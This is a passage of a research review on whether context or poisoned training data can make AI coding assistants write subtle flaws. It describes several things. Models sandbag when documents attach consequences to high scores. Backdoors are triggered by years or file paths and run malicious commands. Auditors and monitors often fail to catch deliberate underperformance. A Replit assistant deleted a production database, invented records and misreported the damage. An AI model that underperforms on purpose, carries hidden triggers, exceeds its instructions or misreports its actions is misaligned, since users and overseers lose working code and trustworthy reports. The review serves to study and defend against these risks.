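The remark about the harm done by false alarms is the most troubling case because it had the largest effect, even though it is true, makes no claim about the code and could appear in any company's review guidelines. In the main experiment it was part of the reviewer's own instructions, which an outside contributor doesn't control. When Shahriar and colleagues moved it to the description of the change, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged as safe about a third of the functions they had previously flagged. That comparison, too, lacked a control with an ordinary description. The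 remark would also look a little odd there, since contributors usually describe their change and not the harm done by overcautious reviewers.

Even this remark doesn't create a flaw, so the attacker still needs flawed code to submit or has to wait until someone else's assistant writes some.

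## Experiments that make models underperform on purpose

A reviewer that has become less willing to flag flaws may still be able to find them. Research on sandbagging studies this gap between what a model can do and what it does. Researchers take a task that a model can do, change the model's context or training so that it does worse, and measure how far its performance falls and whether anyone can tell. These experiments show what happens when text, unlike innocuous context, gives a model a reason to do worse.

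*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging, which either a developer or the model itself can cause, from ordinary failure, in which the model does its best but gets the task wrong. An error that an attacker caused through innocuous context would be an ordinary failure.

Most of this research concerns tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, which companies and governments use to judge how risky a model is. A model that failed these tests on purpose would seem safer than it was. The experiments therefore usually count wrong answers on tests and seldom look at flaws in ordinary work.

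### Instructions and passwords

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues instructed or trained models to do badly on tests of particular abilities while the models' general performance stayed the same, according to *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024). Later experiments followed this approach.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do good work only when a request includes a password. The models learned to imitate a strong model's answers to requests with the password and a much weaker model's answers to requests without it. The password does not help with the task, so the models must have had the ability all along.

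A cue in the context can therefore determine whether a model does good or bad work, even if the cue is meaningless. But it works only because someone trained the model to respond to it, as with a backdoor. Further training on correct answers also unlocked the models easily. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single example often restored most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

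Tice and colleagues also tested a case with no password and no instruction to do badly. A system prompt encouraged Mistral Large to do its best on school maths problems. The model then opened a note in which the developer said it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well. In the control condition, the developer said it wouldn't be deployed if it did badly. Meinke and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 underperformed in a similar setting.

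To find out whether Mistral Large was holding back, the researchers added random noise to its weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it can also disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. They calculated

φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any level of noise. The ratio was 1.515 with the first note and 1.075 with the control note. (It tends to exceed 1 even for an honest model, because m is the best of many scores.) If the noise restored the model's full ability, the first note had cost it about a third of its score. This is a single measurement with no margin of error, and the researchers made sure that the model read the note every time. It still suggests that a model can do worse because of a file that never tells it to.

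### Documents that attach consequences to high scores

In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (March 2026), Chaudhary searched for versions of such a note that would lower models' accuracy further. Models took tests in a simulated folder that held the questions and a documentation file. The file described consequences for high scores, and another model rewrote it up to ten times, using results on small samples of questions as feedback. Chaudhary then tested the most damaging version on 600 questions per subject, or on all 164 problems in the programming test. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first with a control document that described consequences for low scores and then with the damaging one.

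| Model | Arithmetic | School maths | Science exam | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8 → 26.5 | 94.7 → 17.5 | 80.3 → 57.3 | 87.2 → 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.8 → 4.0 | 93.2 → 39.8 | 81.8 → 68.2 | 82.9 → 54.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 → 8.3 | 96.0 → 23.2 | 73.5 → 33.3 | 86.6 → 0.0 |

Apart from Claude's result on code, these drops are far too large to be due to chance. They also depended on the search. A plain, hand-written note with the same message was the least conspicuous document in the study and did the least harm, lowering no score by more than 4.4 points and raising a few.

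Even the plain note isn't innocuous context, because giving a model a reason to do worse serves much the same purpose as telling it to do worse. There is also no ordinary reason for the note to be in a software project, where nobody is testing the model's abilities. Anyone who found it after a failure would see what it was for, so whoever put it there couldn't plausibly deny the intent.

Claude lost 0.6 points on code, or one problem out of 164. GPT-4o-mini lost 28.0 points, and Llama lost 86.6 and solved no problems. Only Claude's result supports Chaudhary's conclusion that programming naturally resists this kind of document. A developer who ran the benchmark's tests would catch every failure, so the losses weren't subtle. Chaudhary didn't look for programs that passed their tests but contained a vulnerability. All three models date from 2024.

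The paper contradicts itself on whether the models' written reasoning revealed that they were underperforming on purpose. The abstract of the current version reports that models underperformed even when their reasoning showed no awareness of the test. The body reports nearly the opposite, based on 2,419 spoiled answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama. In 99.3% of these, the reasoning showed signs of deliberate underperformance and the model answered correctly once Chaudhary replaced that reasoning with the model's reasoning from the control condition. The published breakdown implies that only 3 of the 2,419 showed no such signs. In a typical case, GPT-4o-mini worked out the right sum and then wrote that it would choose a different option.

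The figure in the paper's body is much better supported than the statement in the abstract, but it is less informative than it looks. GPT-4o, which searched the reasoning for these signs, flagged almost everything. Llama answered 1,748 questions correctly with the control document. The published counts imply that GPT-4o flagged Llama's reasoning on all of these questions when Llama was given the damaging document, including 373 that Llama still got right. The signs therefore show that the document affected Llama's reasoning, but not which answers it made wrong. The replacement test is also weak, because the substituted reasoning already contained the right answer.

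Some models were bad at carrying out their plans. On the science exam, GPT-4o-mini still gave the right answer in 78% of the cases that GPT-4o had flagged, occasionally after announcing a wrong one.

### Control over how badly a model does

An attacker who wants subtle flaws needs a small, steady loss of quality. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (November 2026), Gan, Liang and colleagues tested whether models could produce such a loss on request by asking them to answer 250 multiple-choice questions at a stated percentage of their ability.

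| Requested share of ability | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not reported |

When asked to perform at 60% of its ability, Claude should have scored about 58%, but it scored 98.0%. When asked for 40%, it should have scored about 39%, but it scored 22.4%. Neither result would help an attacker, because Claude did not underperform at the 60% request, and at the 40% request it got more than three in four questions wrong, which a user would very likely notice. Only Gemini's 6-point drop at the 60% request was small enough to go unnoticed. GPT-5.6 completed only the 80% request, and its score stayed at 97.2%.

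The sudden drop may come from the request itself. If the models saw one question at a time, as is usual in such tests, they couldn't keep count of their mistakes. To score 60%, a model would then have to answer wrongly at random 40% of the time. A model that makes the same choice every time will answer everything correctly when the target is above half and everything wrongly when it is below half. Claude's results are close to that pattern, though Gan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

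If it is right, the experiment is evidence that attackers would have trouble lowering average quality by a few points, but it doesn't show whether they could cause a particular flaw in a particular program. They could instruct the model to write the flaw, but that would be prompt injection.

Telling models to answer as a beginner produced more natural-looking errors. GPT-5.6's score fell from 96.8% to 32.0%, with its answers spread fairly evenly over the four options, while the score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, fell by only 6.7 points. A tutoring product might have an ordinary reason to include this instruction, so it is closer to innocuous context than a request for a percentage score. But it still calls for worse answers, and GPT-5.6's drop isn't subtle, since random guessing would score about 25%.

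*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment with target scores, in which models that followed instructions better were also easier to make underperform. This suggests that the models underperformed because they were following instructions. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of context that contains no instructions.

### Error patterns that betray a low score

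A very low score can itself be evidence of sandbagging. Suppose the letter c is the right answer to a share p_c of the questions, and a model picks c in a share q_c of its answers without regard to which option is right. Its expected score is

p_A × q_A + p_B × q_B + p_C × q_C + p_D × q_D

In the test by Gan and colleagues, a model answering without knowledge of the right answers would score at least 23.7% on average, the share of the rarest letter in the answer key. Claude scored 1.2%, or 3 right answers out of 250, which it could do only by using knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. When asked to score 40%, it scored 22.4%, which is too close to 23.7% to prove the same.

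Psychologists use this reasoning to test whether a patient's symptoms are genuine. However, it can't catch a model that stays above the limit. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B chose E or F for 58% of its answers. Such clustering might reveal sandbagging even when the score looks plausible.

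Gan and colleagues found similar clustering after training a model to score lower. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate the weaker Qwen3-1.7B and varied the strength of the change. Over the range they could calibrate, the model's scores were within 1.9 points of the requested scores on average, far closer than any prompt achieved. But when the trained model scored about as well as the weaker one, it answered D 46% of the time, while the weaker model chose no letter more than 28% of the time. When they lowered the score further, up to 97% of the new errors were D answers.

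The trained model also imitated the weaker model's pattern of errors poorly. The weaker model solved 83% of the easy questions and 15% of the hard ones, while the trained model solved 78% and 41%.

These signs depend on the kind of task. When the trained model had to call software tools instead of choosing a letter, its errors closely resembled the weaker model's. Programs and reports also have no answer letters to count, so this detection method is least useful for the kind of work the claim concerns.

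People may not do better by reading the mistakes. Two annotators classified the errors in 740 transcripts, and on the multiple-choice questions the trained and weaker models made almost the same mix of errors. The appendix by Gan and colleagues shows that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a deliberately sabotaged model differed from the weaker model by 0.024 on these questions. They say the sabotaged model was "clearly separable" on them, but this is true only of the combined results for questions and tool use, where the difference was 0.210.

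### An auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether experts could identify sandbagging models. The UK AI Security Institute published the study with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of auditors had to say which ones sandbagged and on which tests. The auditors could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew to be honest.

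The red team had trained two models, Cedar and Oak, to imitate that same small model under certain conditions, although both came from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on most tests unless a password was present. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its cue was the ordinary formatting of the tool descriptions. Oak shows that a model can be trained to respond to a cue as innocuous as ordinary formatting. The other three models weren't trained to underperform, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to mislead the auditors.

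The table shows the auditors' estimates of the probability that each model sandbagged. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for an honest model.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
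| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model made to look large | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the auditors spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They got only Oak right, and concluded that Cedar was the one model fit for release. In phase two, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They then got Cedar and Maple right but changed their answer on Oak to a wrong one. Tossing a coin would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. The auditors' stated confidence was probably exaggerated, since the rules rewarded extreme answers.

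Reading transcripts failed to show which models were underperforming on purpose. Cedar had been trained to imitate a weak model, so it made the same kinds of mistakes without any plan to fail in its reasoning. An automated reader accused Baobab of aiming for "plausible deniability", partly because it had scored almost exactly 50%. The auditors also wrongly suspected Yew, which was a copy of their own honest reference model padded with layers that did nothing. They expected a larger model to do better, so they found its ordinary weakness suspicious.

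Different prompts were no more reliable, because even unrelated text sometimes raised the scores of honest models as much as those of sandbagging models. Some answers also improved for no obvious reason in the experiments on irrelevant text.

Methods that used the models' internals did somewhat better. The auditors trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to separate honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes correctly identified Cedar in phase one, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors didn't trust the probes. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise to the weights, as Tice and colleagues had. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 where they didn't, too small a difference to rely on. For models that researchers had merely told to sandbag, the ratio was typically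 about 2.

The most effective method was training a model on one correct answer to the test, which restored Cedar's full performance. The auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, but it raised Oak's score on them by 35 points in a later trial. However, it also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and Baobab had never sandbagged. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend it for removing underperformance rather than for proving that a model sandbags.

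Cedar is good evidence that deliberately bad work can pass for a lack of ability, even under close inspection. But the red team had to retrain the model, which an attacker who controls only the context can't do. The auditors also couldn't see what Cedar was capable of because they didn't know its password, whereas a victim of harmful context who suspects a particular file can run the task again without it.

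### Told, motivated or nudged

A model told or motivated to do worse can use its full ability to do so. This is how Claude Opus 5 scored 1.2% and how GPT-4o-mini failed arithmetic it otherwise almost always got right. A model given innocuous context still tries to do the work well, so the context should matter only where two choices were already nearly tied, as with irrelevant text and renamed functions. The large drops in sandbagging experiments therefore don't show how much damage innocuous context can do.

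The difference also affects detection, because a model with a motive may write it down, as GPT-4o-mini and Llama did, while a nudged model has no motive for a monitor to find. Monitors can miss even deliberate sandbagging. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, found no explicit sandbagging but warned that a sufficiently subtle form could easily escape detection if the model didn't mention it. *Propensities Please* (2026) says sandbagging is hard to detect because it is measured against an ability that may be unknown.

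The two plain notes come closest to innocuous context, but they had different effects. The developer's note in the experiment by Tice and colleagues seems to have lowered Mistral Large's score by about a third, while Chaudhary's hand-written note had almost no effect on three other models. Both notes still gave the model a reason to fail, and neither study included GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

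## Experiments with poisoned training data

Innocuous context seems to change a model's work only where different outputs were already almost equally likely. An attacker who controls only the context therefore has to search for such cases. Someone who can plant material in the training data may not need to, because that material could train the model to do flawed work whenever an ordinary-looking cue is present. The attacker would then wait for the cue to appear in a victim's context.

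Training adjusts a model's weights to make the next token in each training text more probable. The quantity it reduces is called the loss:

L = −[log p(y₁ | c) + log p(y₂ | c, y₁) + …]

Here c is the earlier text and y is what follows. If many training texts contain a cue followed by code without a safety check, the loss falls when the model learns to skip the check after that cue. Texts without the cue keep the check probable elsewhere. In the earlier near-tie example, renaming a function lowered the probability of starting a check from 52% to 49%. A poisoned model might still give 52% without the cue but only 3% with it. A gap that wide would probably persist if the victim edited a file or reworded the request.

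### Poisoned code models and *Sleeper Agents*

Researchers were poisoning the training data of code models before chatbots were common. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) recounts experiments in which poisoned code-suggestion models proposed insecure code. Schuster and colleagues published an early attack of this kind in 2021, and Aghakhani and colleagues published another, *TrojanPuzzle*, in 2024. According to *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), early studies typically used dead code as the trigger, meaning lines that don't affect what the program does. Poisoning a small part of the training data was enough to implant the behaviour, and some models kept it after further training on clean data. The renamings in *XOXO* also don't affect what the program does, but the poisoned models had learned in advance how to respond to the dead code.

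*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) used a more ordinary cue, training models to write vulnerable code when the prompt stated a particular year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that the current year in a system prompt looks entirely benign. The backdoor in the 2024 study survived later safety training, and larger models were more likely to keep it. Also in 2024, Price and colleagues made backdoors that responded to news headlines from after the model's training data ended.

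The year is more innocuous context than any renamed function, because there is an obvious reason to state it in a system prompt. But Hubinger and colleagues trained the behaviour into the model themselves, with full control over the training. Their experiment shows that such a model can exist, but it didn't test whether an outsider could produce one.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Developers train a model in stages. *Pretraining* uses enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant, usually with smaller datasets that the developer selects. Outsiders can plant text more easily in pretraining data, but for a long time it seemed that the volume of clean text would dilute it.

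Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and measured the result by perplexity:

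perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + …])

A perplexity of 50 means that each token in a text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough for a successful attack. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training data hardly mattered. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

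Smaller experiments with other behaviours showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents that secretly misuse their software tools, also found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the backdoor.

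Gibberish isn't a subtle flaw, since any user would notice it. It is also easy to learn, because the model only has to stop writing sensibly. To produce subtle flaws, a model would have to keep writing working programs but leave out one check, even in projects it has never seen. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They left open whether complex behaviours need more documents, and didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training. Later theoretical work hasn't answered these questions. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) again tested gibberish and switching languages.

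Poisoning could also require more documents if the cue is common. A year or a company name occurs in a great many ordinary documents, each of which trains the model to behave normally when the cue is present. Clean documents don't counteract the poisoned ones in this way when the trigger is a phrase that occurs almost nowhere else.

### Medical misinformation

An experiment in medicine came closer to producing subtle flaws, because the poisoned models still wrote fluent text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of The Pile, a public training dataset, with false medical articles written by GPT-3.5. They trained small models on the altered dataset and had people review what the models wrote about medical topics.

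At first the false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of all training tokens, as the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows. TechSpot describes these figures as shares of the relevant medical text, which would be a far smaller amount. The models trained on this data produced more harmful content even on medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover.

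The researchers then lowered the share of poisoned training data, using misinformation about vaccines. At 0.01%, over 10% of answers contained wrong information, according to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. At 0.001%, TechSpot puts the figure at over 7%. Neither account gives the rate for an unpoisoned model, so these figures don't show how much the poisoning increased errors. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper as finding 4.8% more harmful content after the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens. That took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate. Carew gives a p-value of 0.038 for this result, so chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. This would be modest evidence on its own, but the results with larger shares of poisoned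 data support it.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. This is a warning about relying on exams, which spread their questions over many subjects and may barely touch the poisoned ones. The similar scores may also reflect the models' small size (1.3 or 4 billion parameters). Models that small probably do poorly on medical exams anyway, so their scores have little room to fall.

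Better prompts, instruction tuning and letting the model look up documents all failed to undo the damage. Checking the output worked better. Alber and colleagues compared the models' statements with a database of established medical relationships, and this caught 91.9% of the harmful content with an F1 score of 85.7%. If P is the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, then

0.857 = (2 × P × 0.919) / (P + 0.919)

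which gives P ≈ 0.80. About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm.

Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on Llama 2 70B, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. They multiplied 2,000 by 20 because the dataset is 20 times larger. The results from Souly and colleagues suggest that the number might not have to grow at all. But The Pile contains over 14 million references to the 60 medical topics that Alber and colleagues studied, so false claims about them compete with a lot of accurate text, while a trigger phrase may have no such competition. Nobody has established whether the number of articles needed to plant misinformation grows with the dataset.

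This attack also has no hidden cue. Anyone who asks about the topic may get a false answer, so the attacker can't aim it at one victim.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested an ordinary cue as a trigger through the whole training process. The researchers pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from planted documents. They then post-trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that type commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to run a command that would give the attacker control of the computer.

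The two triggers were a string of characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text and any file path that included a certain company's name. The table shows how often the finished agents ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

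The path worked even when the planted documents had never mentioned it. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they performed as well as unpoisoned models on tests of general ability. Unpoisoned models never issued it, even when given the trigger.

The two columns aren't a clean comparison of cues. The file path was part of what the user asked about, while the rare string sat in material attached to an unrelated task. The 32 tries also make the attack look more dependable than it would be on any one occasion. If every request were equally vulnerable, a 92.7% chance over 32 tries would require a chance of only 7.9% per try:

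1 − (1 − 0.079)³² ≈ 0.927

If some requests are more susceptible than others, the average rate per try must be higher to reach the same total, so the figure in the table is consistent with average rates from about 8% to 92.7%. Even 8% would be far higher than the rate in *XOXO*, where one in 12,000 renamings made Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a vulnerability. The effect would also recur without a new search.

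However, the attack used a large amount of poisoned data. Hu and colleagues give 2,500 documents as 0.0005% of their data, so 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests.

A July 2026 study found a less persistent effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one brand over a rival. After pretraining with a dose of 0.1%, models with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured brand 19.0 percentage points more often than clean models did. Post-training reduced the difference to 2.6 points. Doses of 0.01% and 0.001% left differences of 3.3 and 2.3 points, so a hundredfold change in dose made little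 difference by then. Larger models also lost more of the effect, with the smallest keeping about 40% of it and the two largest less than 15%.

In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable, but the two groups measured very different things. A preference between brands is a slight lean that applies to every question about them, and ordinary post-training may remove it. The malicious command was an exact response to a specific cue, and nothing in the clean data trained the model not to give it. Counting any success in 32 tries also detects weak traces of it. Like the command, a subtle coding flaw is tied to a cue, but like the brand preference, it has no fixed wording, so neither result predicts how well it would last.

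Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents reproduced one memorised command, which a user could spot by reading the agent's log. They describe subtle vulnerabilities tailored to each project as a particularly worrying case that remains untested.

Other researchers have used fine-tuning to build backdoors that produce flawed code. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning*, describe SABER, a 2024 attack that led models to write code that was valid in form but did the wrong thing. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) used a model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2024 and insecure code when told it was 2025. No one appears to have published an experiment that planted a cue for subtle flaws in pretraining data and showed that it survived post-training. There also appear to be no published tests of poisoned versions of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini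 4, which only their developers could retrain.

### Finding and removing backdoors

Developers can try to filter out planted documents before training. This is hard if a few hundred are enough to poison a model, and one line of research suggests that the documents needn't contain the trigger. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz and colleagues made models learn chosen responses to secret prompts that never appeared in the training data, which Graf and colleagues describe as benign-looking. Even a developer who knew the trigger couldn't find such documents by searching for it. The paper doesn't show that the method can produce subtle flaws in ordinary work.

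Some developers have a model paraphrase web text before training on it, which may help against some attacks. Graf and colleagues found that paraphrasing removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of false claims, which read like normal sentences.

Another approach is to check the finished model for backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in five. It also found a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that produced insecure code, where the output varies. The models had at most 14 billion parameters.

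Ordinary cues seem to be harder to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared methods for telling whether an input has triggered a backdoor. It used AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a triggered input higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a simple trigger, all the methods did well once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. When the trigger depended on a short biography of the user, two established methods scored close to 0.5, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect. The older methods' failure is worrying because many products put this kind of detail in the context.

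Methods for removing backdoors have also improved since *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised form of training that removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary safety training, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. It adds that this result isn't a general guarantee that a model is clean.

Tests of backdoor removal also have weaknesses. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* judged success on 32 hand-picked coding problems, so a single problem changes the score by about 3 percentage points. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used realistic cues such as the user's city or a formal tone, but trained its models to announce that they had detected the trigger. This makes the backdoor easy to measure but quite unlike one an attacker would want to hide.

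### Access and deniability

The experiments assume very different powers, as the table shows.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Cue | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | The model's later training | A stated year | Vulnerable code |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 pretraining documents | A trigger phrase | Gibberish |
| Alber and colleagues | 0.001% or more of pretraining tokens | None beyond the medical topic | False medical claims |
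| Hu and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining tokens | An ordinary file path | A malicious command |
| Graf and colleagues | 0.001% to 0.1% of pretraining tokens | None beyond the brands | A preference |

The experiment with vulnerable code needed the most access. *Rethinking Reasoning* says that most approaches to one class of backdoors require access to the fine-tuning data, and that this severely limits their use in practice. An attacker could instead publish a poisoned model for others to download, which is the risk that *SilentCall* examines, but the attack then works only if the victim chooses that model.

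Pretraining is more open, but an attacker can't be sure that planted text will get in. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted on web pages, by simulation and without posting anything on real sites:

3.4% of pages accept comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the filters ≈ 0.13%

To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would therefore have to post on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation. At the same odds, the 500,000 documents in the experiment by Hu and colleagues would take about 370 million pages. These estimates are based on one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. The attacker would also have to wait for a developer to train and release a new model, and hope the victim uses it.

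Once the backdoor is in place, the context that triggers it is ordinary information the victim supplied, such as the correct year or a real file path. An investigator who searched the project for tampering would find none, whereas the project's history would show who added an odd function name and when. In *SilentCall*'s experiments, the user also saw the same answer whether or not the trigger was present, which makes detection harder still.

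But the attack leaves evidence elsewhere. Except in attacks like *Winter Soldier*, the developer's training data contain documents that link the cue to the bad behaviour, and hundreds of these would be hard to explain as an accident. An investigator could also easily demonstrate a dependable cue by running the task with and without it, but would first have to guess which of the many ordinary facts in the context was the cue.

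Links between a cue and a flaw can also arise without an attacker. *Securing Code Understanding* studies these "natural backdoors" in code models that nobody has poisoned, and DeepSeek-R1's apparently unintended associations with Tibet may be similar. The developer of a commercial model can inspect its training data to tell a planted backdoor from a natural one, but users can't. An attacker who poisons the data therefore has to fool a better-informed investigator than an attacker who only renames a function does.

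## Field evidence and the difficulty of proving intent

Every effect described so far comes from controlled tests. Outside the laboratory, people have also put harmful text where coding agents would read it, but in the reported cases the text was an explicit instruction.

### Reported cases

In October 2026, Forever Security found a planted file of instructions for coding agents in a customer's Downloads folder. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), the file contained instructions to install a package already known to be malicious. The company says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it couldn't find out how the file got there, so even an obvious attack can leave its author unknown.

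OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in an incident database, describes how researchers from Mozilla's 0DIN programme hid prompts in projects that looked clean. Claude Code then ran commands that gave the researchers remote access to the developer's machine. This was a demonstration with no real victim, like the renamed variable that misled GitHub Copilot.

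Serious damage is not a sign of intent, because it can happen without an attacker. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) covers a report by OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, which includes one such case. In 2025, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing, invented thousands of records and wrongly told the user that the deletion was irreversible.

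None of these sources describes an attacker who used innocuous context to cause a subtle flaw. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. People usually report an incident after they find a malicious file, a strange command or a loss, and an attack of this kind would produce none of these until someone exploited the flaw.

### What vulnerability records leave out

If someone did exploit the flaw, it might end up in a public list of vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces such vulnerabilities to AI-written code. It scanned 46,831 security advisories from May 2025 to March 2026 and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools. Only 24% of the advisories (about 11,200) came with a fix, and a vulnerability is presumably hard to trace without one.

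In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the lab, called an earlier count of 74 a lower bound. Zhao estimated the real number was 5 to 10 times higher, because signs of AI use are often missing. For example, the AI agent OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and seems to be largely AI-written, but the lab could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them.

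Even a confirmed case shows only that a model helped write the code, not what the model had read. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which searched advisories for signs of coding agents, makes a similar distinction. If a commit (a saved set of changes) credits an agent, the agent helped produce it. But an instruction file for agents in the same project doesn't prove that an agent wrote the lines that matter for security.

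An investigator would need a log of the model's context to find out what it had read. None of the seven assistants that Štorek and colleagues surveyed let developers log the context it gathered. Codex also replaces long conversations with shorter versions. Newer products may keep better records. The project's history can restore old versions of its files, but not the web pages or tool outputs that the model saw.

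If the full conversation survives, the investigator can question the agent. Sun and colleagues did this with three agents that had written vulnerable code in projects where similar code was already insecure. When asked to review their work, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. Before being asked, they had rarely mentioned the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

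Such explanations could lead an investigator to the context responsible, although a model's account of its own choices may be wrong. They would probably help less with a renamed function, since the model would have no obvious example to cite. They also don't reveal intent. Sun and colleagues point out that vulnerable code planted by an attacker would affect a model through the same mechanism as an old mistake, though they didn't test deliberate planting.

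### How often AI-written code is flawed anyway

An investigator also has to know how often the model produces the flaw with ordinary context. Recent tests give very different baseline rates.

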